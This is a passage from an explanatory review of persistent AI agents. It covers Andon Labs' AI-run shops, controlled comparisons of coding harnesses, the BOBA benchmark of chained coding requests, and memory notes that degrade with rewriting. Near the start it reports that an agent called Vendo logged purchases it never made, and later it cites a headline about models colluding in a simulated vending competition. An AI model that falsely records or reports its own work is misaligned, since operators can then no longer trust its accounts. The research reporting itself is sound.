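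The same article describes a newer agent, Vendo, which Andon Labs set to buying supplies for a Fortune conference. When dozens of requests came in at once, Vendo lost track of several orders. It also recorded purchases it hadn't made, so an agent was still writing false records of its own work a year after the imaginary security meeting. Vendo then ordered everything the night before the event.

Andon Labs has also moved to larger premises, including a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. In San Francisco, the company took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to open a shop, Andon Market, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*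 reported that soon after the shop opened in April, Luna forecast a profit within three months. By mid-September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Luna also had an unusually clear memory failure. It had written an employee handbook with an attendance rule, but when one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training without applying the rule. In a post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs wrote that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the company eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider the employee. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried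 it out.

The handbook was evidently still in storage, so Luna had written the rule down but failed to retrieve it. The delay lasted weeks according to the Star and months according to Stan. Either way, a search tool was no use until someone other than the manager thought to search.

IEEE Spectrum, also quoted by Slashdot, reports a smaller example. In photos of the shop floor, Luna keeps mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to remove it. One line in a memory store could prevent this if someone corrected Luna and Luna read the line before looking at the next photo.

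### Who did the learning?

An agent has learned from experience if it does better because of something it stored during its own work. It may also do better because someone rewrote its instructions or gave it a new tool, but in that case the operators have learned and have improved the harness. A chart of weekly profits doesn't show which of these caused an improvement.

The operators made nearly all the changes that Anthropic credits for the shop's recovery. In the first phase, Claudius gave customers low prices and optimistic delivery times, so people wrote a procedure that made it check both. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, which is a good description, but people at Anthropic and Andon Labs did the remembering. In the banking experiment, by contrast, the agent wrote its own rules after each conversation. Neither of Anthropic's reports gives an example of Claudius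 writing a rule that later made the shop more profitable.

Custom Concierge is the closest example of Claudius learning from its deployment, since it took an employee's suggestion and turned it into a service. But Claudius also accepted the advice about discounts and followed it for only days. The customer database is harder to classify because people supplied the software, while the entries recorded the agent's own dealings. Those records may well have helped, but to measure how much, Anthropic would have needed a baseline without memory, such as a second shop whose records it regularly wiped.

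The shop experiment had no such baseline or any other control group. The model and harness changed together, so the figures can't show how Sonnet 3.7 would have done with the new tools, or Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones. Customer behavior changed too. Anthropic says its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced the discounts even if the software had stayed the same. Staff also stepped in when things went badly wrong, which hid some of the effects of the agents' mistakes.

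Anthropic attributes the improvement mainly to procedures and tools, while Andon Labs emphasises better models. When it launched its San Francisco shop, Andon Labs wrote that frontier models had become so good that vending machines were too easy for them, in a post quoted by Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. Project Vend can't separate these explanations, though controlled comparisons of harnesses can.

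The case is useful because it shows problems that benchmarks leave out. The designer of a memory test would be unlikely to think of the onions, or of a customer who pays for credit with the same credit. But the case is weak evidence that a persistent agent gets better at a job by doing it, and the episode of the discount codes is evidence against that.

### The simulated shop

Andon Labs had also published a simulated version, Vending-Bench, before Project Vend began. In the second edition, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and has to cope with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and demands for refunds. This takes many millions of tokens. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000.

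In a competitive version reported on 3 August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182 (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). Rivals take some of each other's customers, so this figure isn't comparable with the $63,000 or with scores from the version where an agent trades alone.

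The simulation results cast doubt on the idea that the real shop recovered simply because newer models are better shopkeepers. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on Vending-Bench than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, according to Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). The upgrade from Sonnet 3.7 probably did help Claudius, but confirming that would also require testing both models with the same harness.

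## One model in several harnesses: what the scaffolding adds and costs

A controlled experiment can separate the effect of the harness from that of the model, which Project Vend couldn't do, by giving one model the same tasks in several harnesses. Researchers published many such experiments in 2026, and the results seem to contradict each other. In some, changing the harness moved a model's success rate by 20 to almost 50 percentage points. In the one with the best controls, no harness was detectably better than another on average, although one could cost three times as much.

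### Holding the model fixed

Most of these experiments use coding tasks that a program can score, such as the 500 real bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the harness gives the model a fresh copy of the faulty project, and the agent succeeds if its repair passes the project's tests. The researchers compare harnesses task by task and add up the tokens and money each used. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, points out that comparisons of agents running on different models can't isolate the harness's effect.

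The harnesses are usually complete products. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and never shortens the conversation. Claude Code and the open-source alternative OpenCode add much longer instructions, tools for reading, searching and editing files, and automatic summaries when the conversation gets too long. These experiments start every task afresh, so they measure what the harness contributes apart from memory.

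### Gaps of up to 48 points

The largest gap comes from the 2025 Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose results are cited in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini scored nearly 48 points higher in one harness than in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a harness made for coding, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, respectively. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites another comparison, in which one model's scores across five harnesses spanned 27.4 points.

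Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses and running each combination twice on 100 tasks. The minimal harness had no retries, no checks and no way to shorten the conversation. The fullest had all three and could return to an earlier state after a mistake. Moving from the minimal harness to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 points for two of the models and 13 for GLM-5.1, while changing the model within one harness changed scores by only 2.5 to 5 points.

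They conclude that the harness often matters more than the model when the models are of similar ability. But they picked the three models because their leaderboard scores were almost the same, and designed the three harnesses to be different, so the harness was likely to matter more. The experiment does show that a very basic harness can hold back a good model.

### Running the same thing twice

Liu and Han published their own experiment in October 2026, with a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. An agent's behaviour is partly random, so the same agent may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. To account for this, they reran unchanged combinations of model and harness and tested whether switching the harness changed the results more than a rerun did.

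Seven models, from small Qwen models to Claude Opus 5.5, attempted the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified using Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Averaged over the models, Claude Code was 0.4 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent and 1.5 ahead of OpenCode. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero, and the data rule out an average difference of more than 5 points between any two harnesses.

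Rerunning an agent typically changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. The agents also edited much the same files after a change of harness as they did after a rerun.

Four of the models also attempted 447 other tasks, which allowed a tighter estimate. Claude Code, a full commercial product, and mini-SWE-agent, which has a single tool, differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

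Some models were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses on the larger set. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. When the model hit this limit in Claude Code, the harness prompted it to continue. OpenCode had no such step, and 34 of its attempts ended at the limit, 33 of them failures. With a higher limit, OpenCode passed 99 of 146 attempts at the affected tasks, up from 86, which fits this explanation but could be chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than 2 on the larger set.

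### Why the studies disagree

Chance explains many of the smaller gaps. Liu and Han calculate that a single comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of 5 points four times in five. In their first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart. In the second they were 3.4 points apart, a difference that was statistically significant on its own but not when both runs were combined. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has advertised that its own harness scores 2.4 points higher than Claude Code. Even if that gain is real, one run over several hundred tasks would probably miss it.

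A gap of 20 points, let alone 48, is too large to be chance, since the ten reruns of an unchanged agent that Liu and Han cite spread by at most 6 points. A poor fit between the harness and the task or model is a better explanation. In the comparison with the 27.4-point gap, one harness scored 19.1% when the researchers connected it to the benchmark with minimal code, and 73.4% when they connected it fully. The general-purpose harness in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard may have had similar trouble with coding tasks.

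A clearer case is *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. Nine of the models scored between 5.0 and 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. In the logs, Qwen repeatedly called tools that Goose didn't have, nearly always one for reading files. Other models read the files from the command line instead. Even when Qwen found another way to read them, it sometimes kept reconsidering details and never wrote the files the task required. Most of this problem occurred with Qwen in two harnesses, Goose and Nanobot, and an average over all ten models would hide that.

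Some of the large gaps between harnesses may also be due to older models. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected public SWE-bench Verified scores for two generations of Claude. The OpenHands harness beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Model age can't explain all of the large gaps, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the best models of 2025 and still scored 34 points lower in one harness than in another.

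The effect of a harness also depends on the tasks. For Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was the worst harness on Liu and Han's larger set of bugs and the best in Harness-Bench. On 26 Harness-Bench tasks involving images or other non-text files, Kimi K3 scored 28.1 in OpenAI's Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw, though these figures are rough because there were so few tasks and each was run once. Liu and Han found no difference between their harnesses on spreadsheet and data-analysis tasks, but they tested only one model on them.

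No harness is best everywhere. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four harnesses on six benchmarks and also found that the ranking changed with the model and the task. OpenCode came first overall in those tests and had the highest average score in Harness-Bench, but it came last by a very small margin in Liu and Han's main comparison. The most plausible reading is that a badly fitting harness can ruin a good model's results, while well-connected products usually score within a few points of each other on familiar coding work.

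### Do better models need less help?

Yao and colleagues measured how much each model's average score varied across the seven harnesses. Better models tended to vary less. The rank correlation between a model's average score and its variation was −0.76, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. This is partly arithmetic, because a very low score on one harness both lowers a model's average and increases its variation. Without Qwen, the most extreme case, the correlation was −0.67, which is still fairly strong but based on only nine models.

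The average score also gives credit for partly finished work. A Harness-Bench job might require an agent to check some records, update a spreadsheet and write a matching report, and the agent gets full credit only if every part is right. About a quarter of attempts at the general tasks earned full credit. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score of any model, and that score varied little between harnesses, but it earned full credit on 23% of attempts in Claude Code and 32% in Hermes, its lowest and highest rates.

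Users can gain something by matching the harness to the model. Yao and colleagues used some of the tasks to choose a harness for each model, then tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using one shared harness, this raised the share of tasks completed with full credit by 2.53 to 2.73 percentage points, or about one more task in 40. The average score hardly changed. They ran each combination only once, so some of the apparent differences between harnesses are due to chance, which makes it harder to pick the right one.

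Hu and colleagues tested the effect of model strength more directly, running five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 300 bug repairs from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, however, OpenCode barely helped the weakest, helped the mid-strength ones more, and scored about the same as mini-SWE-agent with the newest (34.3% against 33.7%). Perhaps the weakest model couldn't use the extra tools and the strongest didn't need them. But with only 300 tasks, gaps of this size could also be due to chance.

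The trend reversed on harder and less familiar work. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from scratch, using a working copy to find out what the program should do. Only the newest models did consistently better in the more complex harness, OpenCode. Across all 200 tasks, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent and 51.7 in OpenCode, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1 and 52.5.

Hu and colleagues then added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to see where such gains came from. Dedicated file tools added 4.6 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Helper agents with narrow jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 and 4.5 points. Helpers with general roles, such as "architecture design", lowered the scores.

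Shortening the conversation cut input tokens by 54% for Qwen and 77% for DeepSeek, but lowered their scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it removed requirements that the agent needed later.

### What a solved task costs

The cost per solved task is the average cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed, so it includes the cost of failed attempts. The table gives this cost for GLM-5.3-Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model, in Liu and Han's first run on the 45 hard tasks. The third row is the product of the first two, and the last row is calculated from the two above it. Prices are in Chinese yuan.

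| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per attempt | 88.1 | 80.2 | 55.1 |
| Input tokens per step | 75,286 | 45,897 | 35,039 |
| Input tokens per attempt | 6.6 million | 3.7 million | 1.9 million |
| Cost per attempt | 1.81 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Tasks passed (of 45) | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| Cost per solved task | 3.70 | 2.18 | 1.40 |

The token counts are so high because the harness resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. Claude Code begins each request with about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Over 88 steps, Claude Code's opening text alone comes to almost 1.5 million tokens. The provider charges 29% of this model's full input price for text it has recently processed, so the repetition still adds to the cost.

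Across this run and a rerun, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, or roughly 60 and 20 US cents. Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the difference was real, Claude Code's five extra successes cost about 25 yuan each.

The same arithmetic applies to memory. If a harness loads a 2,000-token file of notes at the start of an 88-step session and keeps it in the conversation, the notes add about 176,000 input tokens over the session. The notes may save enough steps to offset those tokens, but comparing success rates alone won't show whether they do.

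Other models gave quite different results. Claude Opus 5.5 cost between $0.39 and $0.42 per attempt in all three harnesses. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite its short instructions, because the model took 141 steps there, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

Spending more per task doesn't reliably produce better results. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.95 per task in Nanobot and $0.32 in OpenClaw, but fully completed fewer tasks in Nanobot (24.8% against 31.0%). Each fully completed task therefore cost $3.82 in Nanobot and $1.03 in OpenClaw.

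In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Pass rates were within 8 points of each other, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That difference deserves some suspicion, since in Harness-Bench OpenCode used only about a third more tokens per task than Goose. Vats and Golev's figures for Goose with Qwen 3.6 Plus imply about 13,000 tokens per attempt over 18 turns. That is a little over 700 per turn, which is very little for a harness that has to send its instructions and a growing conversation each time. Goose reports its tokens differently from the other two harnesses, and its total may leave out most of the repeated text.

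### The work of keeping a harness up to date

Someone also has to build the harness, adjust it when a new model arrives, and remove parts that no longer help. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of this work, drawn from the public development records of five open-source coding harnesses. Their developers published between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, compared with 0.8 for Microsoft's code editor VS Code. About 30% of the changes fixed bugs. OpenCode had 3,965 unresolved reports from users about nine months after its first release.

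Ben Sghaier and colleagues then tested whether this activity made one agent better. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a harness from Alibaba, twice each on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the same Qwen model. The success rate fluctuated around an average of 30.5%, with no significant trend. Average token use per task rose more than 70%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones.

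The developers' work may still have been useful. They may have been adapting Qwen Code to newer models than the one in the test, or adding features that bug repairs don't need. The ten-minute limit on each attempt may also have counted against later releases, because they took more steps. But one release, which came out a day after the previous version, is hard to defend because it used 52% more tokens for the same success rate of 26%. It had passed all the project's automatic checks, which tested whether the code ran correctly, not how well the agent worked.

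Removing parts of a harness also takes work, but it can improve results. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a report from the web-hosting company Vercel, which said that one of its agents went from an 80% success rate to 100% after its tools were cut from 15 to 2. They also describe how Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, and separated the model from the harness in another product because a harness's built-in assumptions go out of date. These are companies' accounts of their own products, without a control group.

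There is therefore very little evidence on what engineers' work on a harness costs. Releases and bug fixes show activity, but neither Ben Sghaier and colleagues nor the harness comparisons measure engineers' hours or pay. AI may do some of this work, since Ben Sghaier and colleagues suspect that AI reviewers help explain how quickly these projects approve changes. A company deciding whether to build its own harness can estimate the token bill fairly well but would have to guess the cost of upkeep.

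### A crutch, or a lasting part?

One view is that a harness makes up for a model's weaknesses, so better models will stop needing it. Liu and Han provide some of the best evidence for this. They ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on the 45 hard tasks, and it passed 35 or 36. They then tried removing the file-editing tools, removing the command line, and using a release from a year earlier. Every version passed between 34 and 37 tasks, so a year of work on the harness made no detectable difference to the success rate on this benchmark. The older release cost less than half as much, mainly because it didn't turn on the model's extended reasoning by default.

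Training is also replacing some of what the harness does. In their survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe how developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors. A harness that spells out these steps may then use more tokens without improving the results.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that models will always need a harness. A model can't detect that a command failed unless the harness reports the failure. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it still can't restore an earlier version of a file that was never saved. They also point out that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved. This is weaker evidence, because it shows what developers chose to build, and Qwen Code grew through 35 releases without solving more tasks. The ProgramBench results are better evidence, because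 even the strongest models gained 7 to 9 points from a fuller harness.

Both views can be right, because they are mostly about different parts of the harness. Instructions on how to plan a repair or search a project are the most likely to become unnecessary. But a model that only produces text still needs other software to run commands, enforce permissions and keep records. Guo and colleagues likewise expect training to move the boundary between model and harness without removing the harness. As long as the weights stay frozen, the harness also has to provide memory between sessions, though that part could be very simple.

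## Coding agents that build on their own earlier work

The harness comparisons gave an agent a fresh copy of the project for every task, so a bad repair couldn't affect later tasks. When an agent works on one project for months, new features depend on code it wrote earlier, so its mistakes can cause problems later. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by two Amazon researchers (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), tested coding agents on 20 requests in a row on the same project. On average, everything worked at the end in only 51% of attempts. Agents rarely noticed their own mistakes, and most of what they broke was never fixed.

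### Twenty requests on one project

The requests come from the recorded code changes of 140 open-source Python projects. Cuadron and Gupta started with each project's oldest change and grouped consecutive changes until the group altered both the program and its tests. Tests are short programs that check whether the code works. A group became a request only if its new tests failed before the developers' changes and passed after them. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests each.

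A language model, usually a version of Claude Opus, turned each set of new tests into a written specification without seeing the developers' code. Models from three companies then had to agree that the specification was sufficient. The developers' own code had to pass every test at every step, so each chain has at least one solution. Excluding the first request in each chain, about 73% of requests use something that an earlier request introduced.

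When the agent submits its work, the harness deletes the conversation. The next conversation starts with only general instructions, the new specification and the repository as the agent left it. The agent gets no summary of its earlier work, isn't told whether that work passed, and doesn't know that its task is part of a chain. It can learn about its earlier work only from the repository, which includes a record of changes.

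After each submission, a separate program runs hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, except tests that the developers' later changes made obsolete. A chain passes if the repository passes every test after request 20. A strict pass also requires that every request worked when the agent submitted it and that nothing broke along the way. A regression is a test that passed before a submission and fails after it. If request 7 breaks a feature from request 3 and the agent repairs it at request 12, the chain can still pass, but not strictly. The break still counts towards the regression rate.

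### Results by model

Each model attempted every chain eight times in mini-SWE-agent. The first three columns are percentages of attempts, and the last is a percentage of chains.

| Model | Pass | Strict pass | Any regression | Passed at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 22.9 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6 | 50.5 | 28.1 | 82.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2 | 38.7 | 35.1 | 63.9 |
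| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5 | 38.2 | 40.5 | 72.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 39.8 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1 | 40.9 | 30.1 | 77.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3 | 37.6 | 37.8 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2 | 33.3 | 42.2 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 33.7 | 42.8 | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2 | 27.5 | 42.4 | 60.0 |

The pass rates are uncertain by about 6 points either way, so the order of the seven models in the middle means little.

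Cuadron and Gupta contrast the 51% with the 95% of requests that the same agents complete one at a time. Much of that drop would occur even if earlier mistakes didn't cause later ones. An agent that gets each request right 95% of the time, independently, will get 20 in a row right only 0.95^20, or 36%, of the time. The average strict pass rate was just under 40%. For each model, a constant failure rate predicted the strict pass rate to within 3 percentage points, although some models failed more often late in the chain.

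Of the 12,401 tests that started failing during the first attempts, only 27% ever passed again, usually within a request or two. The agents caused a new failure in 8.6% of requests. In another 18.3%, they broke nothing new but left an old failure in place.

Flaws in the benchmark may have caused some of these failures. A model that re-examined the doubtful cases classified about one failure in six as a test error, because the tests required more than the specification or contradicted it. No human has yet reviewed the specifications. The projects are also small, with a median of 424 lines of code when their first chain begins, so the results may not apply to a large company's software.

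### A wrong assumption at request 9

One chain comes from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels a programmer puts above a function to change how it behaves. Each decorator, used alone, had to turn the function into a command. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote this correctly.

Request 9 required the decorators to work when stacked on one function. Under its specification, two of them should contribute details and the third should finish creating the command. The specification didn't cover decorators used alone.

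By then the agent had no memory of request 8. It looked for older behaviour to preserve, but found that the latest change had added the decorators and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve." It rewrote two of them so that they did nothing without the third, tested the stacked form, and submitted. The hidden test for request 9 passed, but two tests from request 8 now failed. They were still failing after request 20, so the chain failed.

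The assumption was wrong but understandable. Four of the other nine models broke the same two tests on their first attempt, and only 12 of 24 graded attempts at request 9 succeeded. A one-line note from request 8 might have prevented the mistake.

Regressions like this one made up 44% of the first failures in a chain, and most broke something the agent itself had added. In 38.5% of first failures, every test for the new request passed and only older features broke, so a benchmark that tested only the new feature would have accepted the work.

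Keeping the same conversation across requests may help. In an earlier set of runs, Cuadron and Gupta let one conversation continue through the whole chain. Claude Fable 5 completed all 20 requests without a failure in 65.7% of chains, compared with 36.4% on its first attempts with fresh conversations. The corresponding rates were 52.1% and 36.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 48.2% and 32.9% for Kimi K3, and 43.9% and 32.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of runs weren't designed to be compared, and the continuous ones stopped at the first failure, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But gaps this large suggest that an agent breaks less when it still has the record of what it built and why.

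### Other harnesses didn't help

To test whether mini-SWE-agent was the cause, Cuadron and Gupta reran 58 chains from 52 repositories in three other harnesses: OpenAI's Codex CLI, the OpenHands SDK and pi. They used Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. None of the 12 combinations of model and harness raised the model's pass rate. The differences ranged from zero to a loss of 29 points, and seven of the 12 could be due to chance. GLM-5.3-Flash did clearly worse in all three harnesses, and its regression rate rose from 26% to between 36% and 62%.

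When a chain failed both in mini-SWE-agent and in another harness, the first failure came at the same request in 139 of 264 cases. This suggests that some requests are hard for a given model in any harness. With only 58 chains, though, the test could easily miss a gain of a few points. All the harnesses started each request in a fresh conversation, so the test provides little evidence about a harness that carries notes forward.

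### Why the agents didn't notice

The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the request's hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%). An agent that has misunderstood a request will usually write tests with the same misunderstanding.

Reviewing finished code didn't work either. The ten models judged pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same request and were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, still accepted 77% of the incorrect solutions. GPT-6 Astra was stricter, but it rejected 58% of the correct ones.

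A little outside help did more. In another run, whenever the agent's work failed the hidden tests, the harness reported the failure without the reason and gave the agent one chance to fix it. The average pass rate rose from 51% to 59%. Gains ranged from 1 to 22 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 went from 66.8% to 73.9%. But the repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 points. In separate experiments with a continuous conversation, naming the failed tests raised GPT-5.6 Sol's repair rate from 30% to 46%.

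Cuadron and Gupta estimate that running the hidden tests once costs about a tenth of a US cent. Writing the tests is the expensive part, but here the projects' developers had already written them.

### Training agents without resets

BOBA keeps the repository but clears the conversation. Romain Froger, a PhD student at Meta, and his colleagues let both persist in their late-2026 paper *No Reset: Evaluating and Training Persistent Agents on Task Sequences*. According to *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026), they turned SWE-bench Pro and their own assistant benchmark, *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), into sequences of tasks. In GAIA2, an agent handles requests across simulated apps such as email, calendars and shopping. Messages and events keep arriving while the agent works, sometimes changing what it has to do (*Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, 2026).

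Agents that did well on isolated tasks became noticeably less reliable as conversation, files and earlier mistakes accumulated. Voss gives no figures for the decline, so its size can't be compared with BOBA's.

The proposed remedy is sequential reinforcement learning, or Seq-RL. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment resets after each practice task, so an agent loses no reward for changes that would cause problems in later tasks. Seq-RL trains the agent on a series of tasks without resets. If the agent deletes a contact during the second task and needs it for the fifth, it can lose reward on the fifth, so training can discourage the deletion. This training happens before release, so the weights can still be frozen afterwards.

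Voss reports that Seq-RL made agents more reliable in continuous sessions, and that the improvement carried over to new kinds of tasks without further training. The result is promising but hard to assess, because he doesn't say how large either effect was or which kinds of tasks were new. Chen et al. (2026) developed a related method, "Connect the Dots", which alternates during training between solving a task and updating what the agent has recorded about its environment.

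In robotics, *CRONOS* (2026) compared robot-control models trained with routine resets of the scene to models trained for longer stretches without them, then gave each robot four tasks in a row. Both kinds of training gave similar results on the first task. On the second, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time after training with fewer resets and 26% after ordinary training, while SpatialVLA succeeded 33% and 18% of the time. The advantage of training with fewer resets was larger by the fourth task, and the trend was similar on sequences that the robots hadn't met in training. A coding agent that builds on its earlier work also has to start from the state it left behind, though editing software is very different from moving objects around a table.

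### Harder tasks, broken code or misleading context?

An agent may fail late in a sequence because the later task is harder, because it left errors in the environment earlier, or because something in its context window is misleading it. A lower score on a long sequence is consistent with all three.

Cuadron and Gupta took points where an agent had unknowingly submitted faulty work, let it continue, and counted how often it failed the next request's own tests. For comparison, they then gave three of the models the same requests, with each model starting from the developers' working code.

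| Next request failed (%) | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After work that passed | 3.8 | 4.3 | 9.6 |
| After an unnoticed mistake | 21.8 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Requests that followed a mistake, attempted on the developers' code | 13.1 | 13.5 | 5.6 |

The difference between the first two rows overstates the harm for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, because the requests that followed their mistakes were harder than average. On identical requests, starting from faulty code raised the failure rate by 8.7 points for Fable 5, 15.0 for GPT-6 Astra and 19.4 for Kimi K3, though Fable 5's increase could be due to chance. This comparison is imperfect because Fable 5 and Kimi K3 ran with different reasoning settings on the developers' code, but errors left in the project clearly caused some of the failures.

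When all the earlier work had passed its tests, models did nearly as well building on their own code as on the developers' code, with a gap of at most 4 points. This comparison leaves out the hardest projects, because 40 to 64 of the 140, depending on the model, never reached a point where the comparison was possible.

To test whether the earlier conversation was misleading the agent, Cuadron and Gupta kept the faulty code but started a fresh conversation. If it was, the failure rate should have fallen. Instead, the rate rose by 4.1 points for Fable 5 and hardly changed for Kimi K3 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment counted only failures of the new request's own tests, so it would miss any extra regressions caused by forgetting earlier work.

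A fresh conversation also can't remove misleading material from the repository. In a chain from lkml, a library for a data-modelling language, request 2 asked for one kind of output to be written without a colon. At request 4, which was about something else, Fable 5 ran the project's visible tests and found two that still expected the colon. These tests were out of date because of the benchmark's own design, which forbids agents to modify tests and keeps the updated ones hidden. Fable 5 put the colon back, undid part of requests 2 and 3, and reported that all 87 tests passed. It had repaired the damage by the end of request 7. BOBA can't measure how often outdated text misleads agents, because that text sits in the same repository as faulty code.

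*No Reset*, as Voss describes it, separates fewer possible causes. If the sequences reuse the original benchmark tasks, comparing each task alone and in sequence can rule out harder tasks as the explanation. But conversation, memory and files all carry over together, so the comparison can't distinguish errors in the files from misleading material in the context.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, reset the environment once partway through and compared scores on the same later questions with and without the reset, which kept task difficulty constant. Resets helped where the agent had been doing badly and hurt where it had been doing well, perhaps because they cleared away faulty work in some sessions and useful work in others. But the researchers sorted the sessions by accuracy on the same questions they then compared. Even if the reset did nothing, sessions that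 scored badly partly through bad luck would tend to improve on a second run, and lucky ones would tend to get worse. Sorting the sessions by accuracy on questions before the reset would have avoided this.

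## Notes that get worse each time they are rewritten

A one-line note might have stopped the coding agent from breaking its own decorators at request 9, but an agent that works for months would write thousands of such notes. Many memory systems keep them manageable by having a model rewrite them as new experience comes in. Zhang and colleagues tested how this rewriting affects the notes in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (May 2026). The notes usually helped at first and then became less useful. In some cases the agent eventually did worse than with no notes.

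### One pass or a stream

The main tests use puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the model has to write a program that makes the same change to new grids. The puzzles come in six families, depending on which objects change (the largest one, for example, or everything inside a frame). Any family can be combined with any of seven changes, such as recolouring or mirroring.

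In streamed consolidation, the model solves a puzzle, distils the solution into a lesson, rewrites its notes to include the lesson, and starts the next puzzle with the new notes. Each rewrite completely replaces the old notes. The model can keep an entry, merge it with others or add a new one, and any entry it leaves out is lost. In one-pass consolidation, the model sees all the solved puzzles together and writes its notes once.

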